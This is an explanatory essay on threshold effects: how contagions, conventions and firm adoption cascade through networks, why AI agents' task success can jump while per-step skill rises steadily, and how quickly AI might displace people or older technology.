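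Links between distant parts of a network usually speed up a simple contagion, and a few can carry a disease between otherwise separate communities. They may not help a complex contagion. For example, a ring might link each node to the two nearest nodes on either side, with every node having a threshold of two. If two adjacent nodes adopt, the next node is linked to both, so it adopts too, and the contagion moves steadily around the ring. A random link across the ring connects a distant node to only one adopter, so the distant node doesn't adopt.

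A bridge needs three links to carry the contagion across, two to tip one distant node and a third to help that node tip its neighbour. If the threshold is a, the minimum is a(a + 1)/2 links, or 10 for a threshold of four. Centola and Macy kept the total number of links fixed, so every long link replaced a local one. On this ring the local bridges are exactly three links wide, so removing one link stops the contagion at that point. Rings with more neighbours per node have links to spare. With ten neighbours the local bridges are 15 links wide, so a little rewiring can speed up the contagion, but too much stops it altogether.

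This result depends on exact thresholds, as does the fragility of Granovetter's crowd. Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018), in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, gave a node with only one adopting neighbour a small probability q of adopting anyway in each round. On a ring of n nodes, with four neighbours each, the contagion needs at least about n/4 rounds to reach everyone. When Eckles and colleagues kept the links between immediate neighbours and replaced the others with random ones, the time grew at most in proportion to √n/q, apart from a factor that increases very slowly with n. In large networks, random links therefore speed up the contagion if q is well above 1/√n, which is 0.1% for a million people.

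The contagion first spreads slowly along the ring through occasional adoptions after a single contact. Once the stretch of adopters is long enough, two of its random links are likely to lead to the same distant node, which then adopts and starts a new stretch. Eckles and colleagues point out that in field data, people often adopt after contact with one adopter, and a second adopter raises the rate less than fivefold. They also simulated rewiring in hundreds of real social networks and found that it sped up the spread.

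Their conclusion holds only if people who adopt mostly stay adopters. If people reconsider in every round, early adopters tend to drop out before enough of their neighbours join them. Long links therefore probably do speed up the spread of decisions that are hard to reverse, while Centola and Macy's warning applies better to behaviour that people abandon as soon as those around them do.

### Firms that copy successful rivals

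Which people or firms an adopter pays attention to can matter as much as how many. In *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades*, Almirall, Willmott and Cortés (2026) simulated 1,000 firms over 100 periods. Each firm observed about four others, and thresholds averaged 70%. Digital firms' returns averaged 150% per period, compared with 15% for traditional firms, but varied much more.

Almirall and colleagues compared two ways firms might copy each other, in simulations that started with 1% of firms digital. When firms counted all their neighbours, adoption barely rose, and the median run ended with 1.2% of firms digital. When firms counted only the neighbours that were outperforming them, a rapid cascade followed in at least 99% of runs. A typical firm with four neighbours and a threshold of 70% needs three digital neighbours under the first rule. Under the second, it needs only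 one if that neighbour is the only one outperforming it. In a third version, firms ignored each other and adopted at a fixed random rate. The median run reached 50% adoption, but the rise from 10% to 50% took 83 periods.

The network also had a threshold. Almirall and colleagues gradually replaced local links with random ones while holding the mean degree fixed, and cascades became common once they had rewired about 41% of the links. Long links helped partly because one successful example was often enough for a firm to adopt, which makes the process close to a simple contagion. In versions where firms observed more neighbours, they usually adopted after several successful examples.

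These numbers come from a simulation, not from data on real firms. The tenfold difference in returns is an assumption, and Almirall and colleagues chose settings at the edge of the transition so that the differences would show up. Still, the results are a reason to be careful with figures on the share of firms using AI, since the same 1% share led to either stagnation or a cascade depending on whom firms copied.

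### Committed minorities

Experiments on social conventions offer a more direct test, because researchers can set the number of early adopters. Most use the naming game, in which players meet in pairs and score points when they choose the same name for something. Nobody is rewarded for group-wide agreement, but groups often settle on one name anyway. The researchers then introduce a committed minority who always give a different name, and look for the smallest share of the group that gets everyone else to switch.

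In 2018 Damon Centola and colleagues measured this critical share at 25% in groups of people. In 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli found values from 2% to 67% in populations of language models, depending on the model. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, cite both results and note that theoretical models give values from 10% to 40%.

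Passaro and colleagues then tested how the network changes the critical share. Querying a language model for every choice would have cost too much, so they used tables of how four models respond to each possible memory of the last five meetings. With these tables they simulated 10,000 agents choosing between two words, for eleven pairs of words. They defined the critical share as the smallest one that overturned the established word in at least half of 200 runs. The medians depended heavily on where they placed the committed agents:

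| Position of committed agents | Network with large hubs | Network with fairly even degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected nodes | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random nodes | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Least-connected nodes | 34.9% | 15.4% |

An attacker who controls the hubs needs about a sixth as many agents as one who places agents at random. As in Watts's model, hubs are effective places to start a cascade, and an attacker who already controls them doesn't have to get them to adopt first.

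Connecting everyone to everyone had different effects in different models. For agents based on Microsoft's Phi-4, displacing the population's preferred word took a median of 29% when everyone could meet everyone, but only 13% when each agent had four fixed neighbours. For Meta's Llama 3.1, the figures were 24% and 31%, respectively. A test in a fully mixed population could therefore overstate or understate a real network's robustness.

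The critical share also depends on which convention is replacing which. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, measured this share for every pair among eight words. In one population based on a DeepSeek model, a minority of 3% could move everyone from one word to another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. Some changes that were impossible directly became possible if the population moved to an intermediate word first, but fewer than 10% of routes through one intermediate word reduced the total share of committed agents needed.

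These results all come from a word game with little at stake, and some of the models, such as GPT-4o, are now several generations old. Their wide range is a good reason not to treat 25% as a general constant for people or AI agents.

### Can anyone measure thresholds in advance?

The main criticism of threshold models is that researchers rarely measure thresholds before a cascade and often infer them from the cascade itself. If the tenth household in a village to adopt something gets a threshold of nine, the model will reproduce the village's history perfectly, whatever the history was. Granovetter himself called this procedure "tautological". Researchers can even infer thresholds this way when nobody is copying anyone. In an example he borrows from the sociologist Max Weber, people in a street open their umbrellas when it starts to rain. They open them in some order, but most are responding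 to the rain rather than to each other.

One reply is to estimate thresholds in one place and use them to predict outcomes in another. Granovetter describes a test by David Dozier, who had records of when women in 23 Korean villages first used family planning between 1964 and 1973. Dozier used 18 villages to estimate how women's thresholds related to their personal characteristics, then predicted adoption in the other five. When the characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, the threshold model predicted far better than standard methods, and many predictions were almost exactly right. When they explained less than half, it did worse. Some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the adoptions took place, which makes the test less convincing.

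The committed-minority experiments are a better reply because the researchers choose the size of the minority and then observe the result. With language models, they can also record how an agent would respond to every possible memory before any cascade begins. Passaro and colleagues ran simulations from tables of these responses, and the results closely matched populations of live models. Researchers will rarely be able to measure a human population this completely. However, Granovetter stressed that thresholds depend on the situation, so an agent's responses in a word game may reveal little about when it would copy another agent's shortcut at work.

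Even good measurements may be too coarse near a critical point. In Granovetter's bell-shaped example, a forecaster would have to distinguish a standard deviation of 12.2 from one of 12.3. Even if a survey of 100 randomly chosen people measured each person's threshold exactly, its estimate of the standard deviation would typically be off by about 0.9. Reducing that error to 0.1 would take roughly 7,400 people.

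## Why can task success jump while skill rises steadily?

An AI agent that repairs a program or checks a set of accounts has to get many steps right in a row. Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and any failed step fails the task. The chance of completing the task is then pⁿ. For a task of 100 steps, that is 13% when p is 98%, 37% when p is 99% and 90% when p is 99.9%. An increase of less than two percentage points in accuracy per step therefore takes the agent from usually failing the task to usually completing it.

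A related quantity is H, the number of steps in a task that the agent finishes half the time. Setting p^H equal to ½ and taking logarithms gives

H = ln(½) / ln(p) ≈ 0.69 / (1 − p)

which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Halving the error rate, 1 − p, roughly doubles H. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this relation to argue that short tests can make AI progress seem to slow down when the length of feasible tasks is growing exponentially. The table follows an imaginary agent whose H doubles at regular intervals:

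| Doublings | H (steps) | Accuracy per step | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 91.7% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 16 | 95.8% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 32 | 97.9% | 11% |
| 3 | 64 | 98.9% | 34% |
| 4 | 128 | 99.5% | 58% |
| 5 | 256 | 99.7% | 76% |
| 6 | 512 | 99.9% | 87% |

An agent can also improve by repairing its own mistakes. If it catches and fixes a share r of its errors, its effective error rate falls to (1 − p)(1 − r). At 99% accuracy per step, H is 69 with no repairs, about 690 if the agent fixes 90% of its errors, and about 6,900 if it fixes 99%. Better error correction can therefore make long tasks feasible even if first-attempt accuracy per step stays the same.

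### Do steps fail independently?

Sinha and colleagues used a very simple task to test the assumption that accuracy stays constant. They gave models a list of words, each with a number. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best performer in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake by turn 15 in more than half of its runs.

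Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Using a larger model reduced the accuracy lost to a long record, but not the accuracy lost to errors in it. Under strict scoring, a task fails at the first error, so this effect matters most in work where someone can still repair mistakes.

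Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show the effect, and reasoning also let models handle far more steps at once. In a single turn, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If steps were independent, these lengths would imply per-step accuracies of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.8%. A short test would hardly separate these three models, all from 2025, although GPT-5 could handle tasks 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro could.

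*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the same reasoning to METR's tests of AI agents on software and research tasks. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to do it, and an agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Ord proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. The time horizon is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This one-parameter curve fitted the data about as well as METR's two-parameter curve. It predicts that the task length an agent completes 80% of the time is 0.32 times the length it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated these lengths at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25.

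Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis that had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

chance of success on a task of length t = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

Here s sets the overall scale, and k = 1 gives the constant failure rate. Estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans, and a value below 1 means the failure rate falls as tasks get longer. The value of k makes a large difference at high reliability. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would reach 99% reliability on tasks of about nine minutes if k were 1, but only on tasks of about half a minute if k were 0.6. METR's own curve fits slightly better still, but Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the Weibull curve does, so we don't currently know how long a task these agents can finish 99% of the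 time.

The failure rate across a set of tasks can fall over time even if the risk of failure within each task stays constant. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. Over the whole mixture, 28% of attempts fail in the first hour, but only 7% of those that survive to the tenth hour fail during it, because nearly all attempts at the hard tasks have already failed by then. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR-style curves can't distinguish this kind of mixture from a risk that falls within each task, or even from one that rises.

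Zhao also tested whether a step stays equally hard when the task around it grows. Qwen3-8B worked through chains of simple arithmetic in which each result fed into the next. It attempted each of 100 problems eight times as a 24-step task and eight times as the first half of a 48-step task. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. A forecaster who treated the 48-step task as two independent 24-step tasks would square the short task's 87% success rate and expect success on at least 76% of the long tasks. Zhao's figures imply that the actual rate was at most 22%.

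Most of this effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens (word fragments) of input. When Zhao gave the model the correct result of step 24 and asked for the second half as a new task, the error rate fell back to about that of a short task. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger gap at 48 and 96 steps. The tests show that pⁿ can be badly wrong even when every step looks the same, but they covered two fairly small models and one kind of puzzle, so the size of the effect may not carry over to frontier agents.

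### What time horizons show

METR's data give more direct evidence that success on a particular task can switch quickly. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually runs each task six times, and if every run were a coin toss, only about 3% of these tasks would have the same result all six times. Most tasks are therefore either well within an agent's reach or well outside it, and the 50% success rate describes the tasks as a group.

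However, six failed runs can't show that an agent "never" succeeds. An agent that succeeds one time in ten has a 53% chance of failing all six.

The horizon has grown quickly. By May 2026 METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because its task collection had too few long tasks. In November it published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

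The doubling time is better established than the horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated both while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

If the failure rate stays constant throughout a task, success on that task rises from 10% to 90% over about 4.5 doublings of the horizon, which takes 16 months at 3.6 months per doubling. The rise takes longer for a varied collection of tasks because success on different tasks rises at different times. On METR's curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it takes 6.3 doublings, or about 23 months. Having many steps is therefore enough to make the rise abrupt compared with the years of near-total failure before it, but it still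 takes a year or more. If errors become more frequent as a task goes on, as in Zhao's arithmetic chains, the rise will be faster.

### Does the scoring create the jump?

Researchers first argued about such jumps in relation to language model size. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which smaller models lacked and larger ones had. According to Hong and Hong's *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Wei and colleagues plotted accuracy against model size for several model families, including GPT-3 and PaLM. In tasks such as arithmetic and translation, they found steps where one might have expected a smooth trend.

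Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring often created the jump. Suppose a model must give a ten-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. As accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 80%, 90% and 99%, the score goes from 0.1% to 11%, 35% and 90%. Giving credit for each correct digit would remove the jump. When they replotted results with such continuous measures, most of the curves became smooth.

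Measures that give partial credit can also mislead. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) argues that some continuous measures ignore the structure of the task. If the correct sum is 21, a measure based on the average distance between digits gives the answers 22 and 11 the same score, although 22 is much closer. A smooth rise on such a measure may be weak evidence that a model is learning to add.

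Even where Schaeffer and colleagues are right about the cause, the jump can matter in practice, because many uses of AI are also all or nothing. A payment with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong account, and a mathematical proof with one invalid step doesn't prove its result. For these uses, the all-or-nothing score is the consequence variable, and accuracy per digit or step is the control variable. In other uses, a partly correct answer still has value. An editor can find and fix two errors in a draft report, so the report's value may rise smoothly with accuracy. Whether a jump in the score becomes an impact threshold therefore depends on how useful a nearly correct answer is.

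Reliability adds another all-or-nothing requirement, even for easy questions. Suppose a model answers 97% of easy questions correctly on a single try. If a test gave credit only for five correct answers in five tries, and the tries were independent, the score would fall to 86%. It would fall less if the model's errors clustered on particular questions. Someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs the stricter score, which can still be far below its maximum when the single-try score is close to its own.

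### Links between concepts

Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the jump to the test, but Lubana and colleagues looked for one in the learning itself. They trained a small language model on an artificial language in which entities, such as "man" or "lawyer", could take only certain properties, such as "tall" or "walk". The language had 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. They trained the model to write valid sentences, unscramble sentences, and build sentences from given words.

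The model learned grammar within about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together, and it improved on the other two tasks shortly afterwards. For the first 10,000 steps or so, its accuracy in matching entities with descriptive properties stayed between 10%, the level expected from guessing the class, and about 15%. It then rose to 30–35%. Lubana and colleagues calculate that memorised pairings could account for at most 20% accuracy, so the model must have been inferring pairings it had never seen.

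They explain this last change with percolation, in which the separate parts of a network join into one giant component as links accumulate. The nodes are entities and properties, and each pairing that appears in the training data is a link. Suppose the data contain tall men, tall lawyers and walking men, but no walking lawyers. The model could still infer that lawyers can walk by following the path from "lawyer" to "tall" to "man" to "walk". Most unseen pairings have no such path when links are few, but a large share gain one once the giant component forms.

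The threshold follows from the same reasoning as for a spreading fault. Let there be E entities and K properties, with each pairing present with probability p. A property leads to about pE entities, and each of those leads to about pK further properties. Two steps through the network therefore multiply the number of nodes reached by p²EK, which exceeds one when

p > 1/√(EK)

A class with E entities and K properties has EK possible pairings, and the threshold lies at about √(EK) links. For one class with 90 entities and 1,800 properties, the threshold is about 400 links out of 162,000 possible pairings.

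If new pairings appear in training at a steady rate, the training time needed to reach the threshold should grow with the square root of K, so four times as many properties should take twice as long. Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties and found this pattern for matching entities with descriptive properties. But for unscrambling sentences that involve such properties, the time grew as K to the power 1.5, so four times as many properties took eight times as long. With 1,800 entities instead of 900, the exponent rose to almost 2, and they have no explanation for this.

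The theory therefore predicted how the point at which the model learns a general structure would move, but not when a practical skill that depends on that structure would appear. Users would be more likely to notice the skill. Lubana and colleagues also tested only how the threshold shifts, not whether it is about 400 pairings per class. Their result makes percolation a plausible mechanism for sudden learning in a small model with an invented language, but it isn't yet evidence that frontier models' abilities appear this way.

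The experiment weakens the claim that scoring explains every jump. Training loss, a continuous measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, also fell abruptly when the model learned each new structure. The falls were less visible in the total loss, which averages over many tasks. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that larger language models can also do no better than guessing on some tasks until their loss falls below a certain value, even when performance on those tasks is measured continuously.

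A model can also change abruptly while its loss falls smoothly. Hong and Hong trained a model with 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on Shakespeare's text. They report that its vocabulary statistics show a distinct transition from fragments to coherent words, with no matching change in the loss curve. Schaeffer and colleagues' account probably explains many of the jumps that researchers reported in 2022, but some changes are sudden even on measures that give partial credit.

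### No scale has equal units

Whether progress looks smooth also depends on the choice of axis. The table of the imaginary agent shows the same improvement in three measures, none of which is capability itself. Accuracy per step seems to level off and H seems to grow faster and faster, while success on a 100-step task follows an S-shaped curve. The scale matters too, because each doubling of H adds as much as all the progress before it on an ordinary axis, but every doubling is the same size on a logarithmic one.

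Equal gains in a benchmark score may not represent equal gains in skill. A thermometer's degrees represent equal steps because physicists have a theory of temperature that lets them check one instrument against another, but AI researchers have no such theory of skill. A rise from 40% to 50% might reflect a small improvement that brought many similar questions within reach, while the next ten points might require a new ability.

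Time horizons have more meaningful units than most scores, but equal increases in time horizon don't always require equal gains in skill. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Difficulty for AI barely increased between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. An AI system whose skill improved at a constant rate would seem to improve quickly through the first range and then slow down.

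Changing a graph's axis can make a steep curve look gradual, but it doesn't change the date when a model first completes a given task reliably. Forecasts about a specific task are easier to interpret than forecasts about the shape of a capability curve.

### Can a smoother measure forecast the jump?

The simplest way to predict a jump is to run more attempts. Suppose an agent completes a 100-step task once in 1,000 tries. If the steps are independent, its accuracy per step is about 93% and its H is about ten steps, so it needs 3.3 more doublings to succeed half the time. At 3.6 months each, that would be about a year's warning. A test with six runs would almost certainly record no successes and give no warning. The forecast depends on the assumption that steps are independent, and running enough attempts becomes expensive when each takes many hours.

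Partial credit gives more information per attempt, but a small error in the estimated accuracy per step can produce a large error in predicted success on a long task. If evaluators observe ten mistakes in 10,000 steps, their best estimate of accuracy per step is 99.9%, which implies a 37% chance of completing a 1,000-step task. Because the number of mistakes varies by chance, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 62%. Observing a million steps would narrow the range to roughly 35% to 39%, but it would not correct for steps that become harder when they are part of a longer task. Zhao suggests using tasks of different lengths that begin with the same steps, and recording whether each run is still correct at fixed checkpoints. Before extrapolating, evaluators could then measure how much harder the early steps become in longer tasks.

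Developers can often predict a larger model's loss before they train it. If a skill appears at a known loss, they can estimate which future model will have it. But researchers must first find that loss, usually by training a model that already has the skill. The method is therefore better at predicting when other models will gain a skill than when the first one will. Lubana and colleagues recommend measuring the structure that a skill depends on, as they did for unscrambling with grammar tests. That could give earlier warning, but only if researchers correctly guess which structure matters.

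Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a task, can help forecast when models will first cross a threshold. Charlie Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that it makes a skill appear in smaller models than would otherwise show it. They measured how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data, then extrapolated to models without fine-tuning. In some cases they could predict whether a skill would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power as the largest they had used. The method requires suitable examples of the task, so researchers can't use it to anticipate a skill that nobody has thought to test.

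## When does AI replace people or older technology all at once?

An AI system that can do a task still has to beat whatever already does it on quality or price. In *Horses*, a talk published on his own site in December 2025, the AI researcher Andy Jones argues that steady progress can therefore lead to sudden replacement. He says engines improved by about 20% per decade for two hundred years, and then 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared between 1930 and 1950. He also gives the example of computer chess, which gained 50 rating points a year. A grandmaster who could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 would have lost 90% ten years later.

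Jones's third example is his own job. He was one of the first researchers at Anthropic, and in 2024 he and other long-serving staff answered about 4,000 questions a month from new employees. That December, Anthropic's model, Claude, became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, questions to staff had fallen by 80%, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month.

Jones is right that a steadily improving technology can overtake a rival quickly, but his figures for both chess and horses make the replacement look faster than it was.

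### Checking the chess example

Chess ratings come with a formula for the score a player can expect. If d is the player's rating minus the opponent's, and a draw counts as half a win, the expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player needs a lead of about 382 points to score 90%. Going from 10% to 90% takes about 763 points, or about 15 years at 50 points a year. Ten years would add 500 points, taking the computer from 10% to about 66%.

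| Years | Computer's rating minus the human's | Computer's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −600 | 3% |
| 4 | −400 | 9% |
| 8 | −200 | 24% |
| 12 | 0 | 50% |
| 16 | +200 | 76% |
| 20 | +400 | 91% |
| 24 | +600 | 97% |

The starting date is also doubtful, at least for the best machines, because IBM's Deep Blue had already beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

The table follows one human player. Chess players range from beginners rated around 800 to a world champion above 2,800, and a computer gaining 50 points a year needs about 40 years to pass them all. AI Impacts, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, estimated that computers actually took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman play. So the change was fairly quick for any one grandmaster but slow for chess players as a whole.

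### Checking the horses

The claim about engines is reasonably accurate. DeLong (2026), in *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*, gives the thermal efficiency of steam engines as 0.5% around 1750, 2% in 1800, 10% by 1850 and 20% by 1900. That is a fortyfold gain in 150 years, or about 28% a decade, though efficiency grew faster before 1850 than after.

The claim about horses doesn't hold up. Agricultural census tables from USDA, the US Department of Agriculture, put the peak at more than 25 million horses and mules in 1920, which matches Jones's starting figure. Another USDA table gives most of the later counts:

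| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Share of 25 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | over 25 million | 100% |
| 1945 | 11.6 million | 47% |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | 30% |
| 1954 | 4.1 million | 17% |
| 1959 | 2.9 million | 12% |

For 7.6 million to be what remained after a 90% fall, there would have to have been 76 million in 1930, three times the peak. The real decline of nearly 90% took about forty years. It was also steepest after the period Jones picks out, with nearly half of the remaining animals disappearing between 1950 and 1954. (The census counted only animals on farms, and its definitions changed a little between years.)

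Engines replaced horses one use at a time. Roots of Progress' *big tech transitions are slow* points out that the first practical steam engine, built in 1712, pumped water out of mines. Engines began to power ships and locomotives about a hundred years later, and farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years after the first engine. Even on a single farm, the change was rarely immediate. In *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture*, Olmstead and Rhode describe a long stage in which farmers kept both horses and tractors, largely because early tractors couldn't do every job.

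### When a falling price passes a rival's

The same argument works for cost. Suppose a new technology gets cheaper every year while the old one's price stays the same. Each buyer has a break-even price, below which switching pays. If every buyer had the same break-even price, they would all switch on the same day, and a chart of the falling price would show nothing unusual that day.

Real buyers differ. They have different wages, different standards of quality and different costs of changing over. If the logarithms of their break-even prices follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the price falls at a continuous rate g, then the share of buyers who have switched rises from 10% to 90% in

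T = 2.56 σ / g

years. The number 2.56 is the distance, in standard deviations, between the 10th and 90th percentiles of a bell curve. In the table below, "within a factor of 2" means that about two thirds of buyers have break-even prices between half and twice the median.

| Annual fall in price | Buyers within 10% | Within a factor of 2 | Within a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1 years | 8 years | 26 years |
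| 50% | 4 months | 2.6 years | 8.5 years |
| 90% | 5 weeks | 9 months | 2.6 years |

So the switch is more abrupt when buyers vary little compared with how fast the price moves. Jones's own job is an extreme case because there was hardly any variation, with one employer, one kind of question and one AI system. He estimates that Claude costs a thousandth of what he does, so its quality, rather than its price, must have delayed the switch.

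Fixed costs are one reason firms switch to AI at different times. Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI and Scale* that because automating a task often requires an upfront expense, such as training or fine-tuning a model, AI's advantage depends on how often a firm does the task. In a simple version, preparation costs F, each use costs m, and a person costs w for the same work. Automation saves money if the firm does the task more than F/(w − m) times. With F at $100,000, w at $6 and m at $1, that is 20,000 times. If F falls to $10,000, the threshold falls to 2,000. Large firms therefore tend to switch first, and smaller ones follow as fixed costs fall.

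The cost of using the old technology can also change. Manuelli and Seshadri (2013), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, found that a standard growth model could explain the slow spread of the tractor between 1910 and 1960 without assuming that anything held farmers back. Tractors kept improving, and horses, which needed more labour, became uneconomic only as wages rose. Tracking only the quality of tractors would have missed the rising cost of using horses.

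### People fill in what machines can't do

Critics of the horse analogy object that a job usually involves many tasks rather than a single contest between a person and a machine, and people do the tasks that AI can't. In Ngo's version of this argument, an industry has a hundred tasks, and output rises a little each time AI takes on another. On this view, many small thresholds add up to a smooth curve.

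Automation can even make the remaining workers more valuable. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas describes a worker who uses the time AI saves to come up with better ideas. That worker becomes more productive, and the firm may pay more to keep them. If this is common, an economy could automate a lot of work without many people losing their jobs.

Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* adds competition to the argument. Before anyone can build an AI system that transforms the economy, many developers will be able to build a slightly worse one that is already worth a lot of money. He therefore predicted that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than today's, would then come before growth of 100%. Christiano defended this view against Yudkowsky in a written exchange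 in 2021.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most of the delay in AI's impact comes after the invention. They distinguish advances in AI methods from useful products, and both from adoption by organisations that have to change their procedures and retrain their staff. They compare AI to electric motors, from which factories gained little until owners rearranged the whole production line, which took decades. Testing and regulation slow adoption further in work where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many people to move into specifying and supervising what AI does.

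Past technology also gives some support to gradualists. *Discontinuous progress investigation*, which extends AI Impacts' search for sudden jumps, lists ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at the previous rate, including the first nuclear weapons and the transatlantic telegraph of 1858. Another 53 events were smaller or less certain. The list probably makes jumps look more common than they are, because the researchers often started from cases that had been suggested as likely jumps.

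However, the list mostly concerns measures of performance, such as the height of a building or the power of an explosive. Horses and chess masters lost their positions without any jump in the performance of the machines that overtook them. The list is decent evidence that AI capability will keep rising smoothly, but it is little evidence about whether a smooth rise will displace people smoothly.

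### When the gaps run out

Gap-filling spreads out the effects of AI, but unevenly. Suppose AI does a share *a* of the work in negligible time and people do the rest. Output per person rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*). Automating half the work doubles output, 90% multiplies it by ten, and 99% multiplies it by a hundred. If *a* rises steadily, most of the gain comes near the end, and at 100% nobody is needed for that work.

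Firms may also wait until AI can automate a whole job. Adopting AI is expensive and disruptive, so Imas expects firms to be keener to invest at that point, which is easier to reach for jobs with few tasks. Wages may be a poor guide to how close a job is to full automation. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* notes that wages can rise while employment falls when the tasks left to people require more expertise.

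A further reply is that gap-filling happens inside organisations that employ people, and those organisations can lose to ones that don't. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, a paper from Google DeepMind, modelled this. Firms in the model can hire people, rent copies of an AI system, or mix the two, and they compete to sell the same product. Imas and colleagues separate competence, which is skill at tasks such as coding and writing, from coordination, which determines how well a firm works as it grows. In a larger firm workers can divide up the work more finely, but they also have to keep track of more colleagues. In the paper's worked example, output per worker peaks at a firm size of

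m* = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

where c is the average coordination score of the firm's members. Higher competence raises output at every size but leaves the best size unchanged.

| Coordination score c | Best firm size |
|---|---|
| 0.75 (most people in the example) | 6 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 |
| 0.95 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 0.999 | 1,749 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

The best size rises without limit as c approaches 1, much as the mean cascade size does when the reproduction number approaches 1. When c is above 1, a single AI firm can take over any market that is large enough.

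People can lose their jobs in this model well before that. Imas and colleagues held AI's competence at 4 and slowly raised its coordination from 0.80. Near 0.85, the number of coders and writers with jobs dropped from twelve to zero. By the paper's formula, an all-AI firm at that point makes about 13.8 units per copy, about the same as a human firm makes per person, and a copy and a person each cost 1. AI's competence was still 4, below the 5 of a balanced human team, so a benchmark that tested one AI agent at a time would have shown a flat line.

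In another run, AI improved within a firm that also employed people. As the AI's competence rose from 3 to about 3.3, the firm cut its human specialists from 4.58 to zero without any jump (the model allows fractions of a worker). So in the same paper, AI displaces people gradually when they work together in a firm and suddenly when their firms compete.

The drop is sudden partly because the example is so simple. The twelve specialists form equally productive teams and have the same minimum wage, so AI undercuts all of them at once. Differences among workers would spread out the drop, just as differences in buyers' break-even prices would. Imas and colleagues describe these results as scenarios that follow from the model's assumptions, not as forecasts.

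Wages may fall before AI replaces people, which would give some warning. In the model, specialists' wages fell from 4.15 to 2.90 when an AI system about as capable as the average person entered the economy, even though all fourteen people kept their jobs. Imas, summarising the project, expects AI's effects to appear in wages before employment or market structure.

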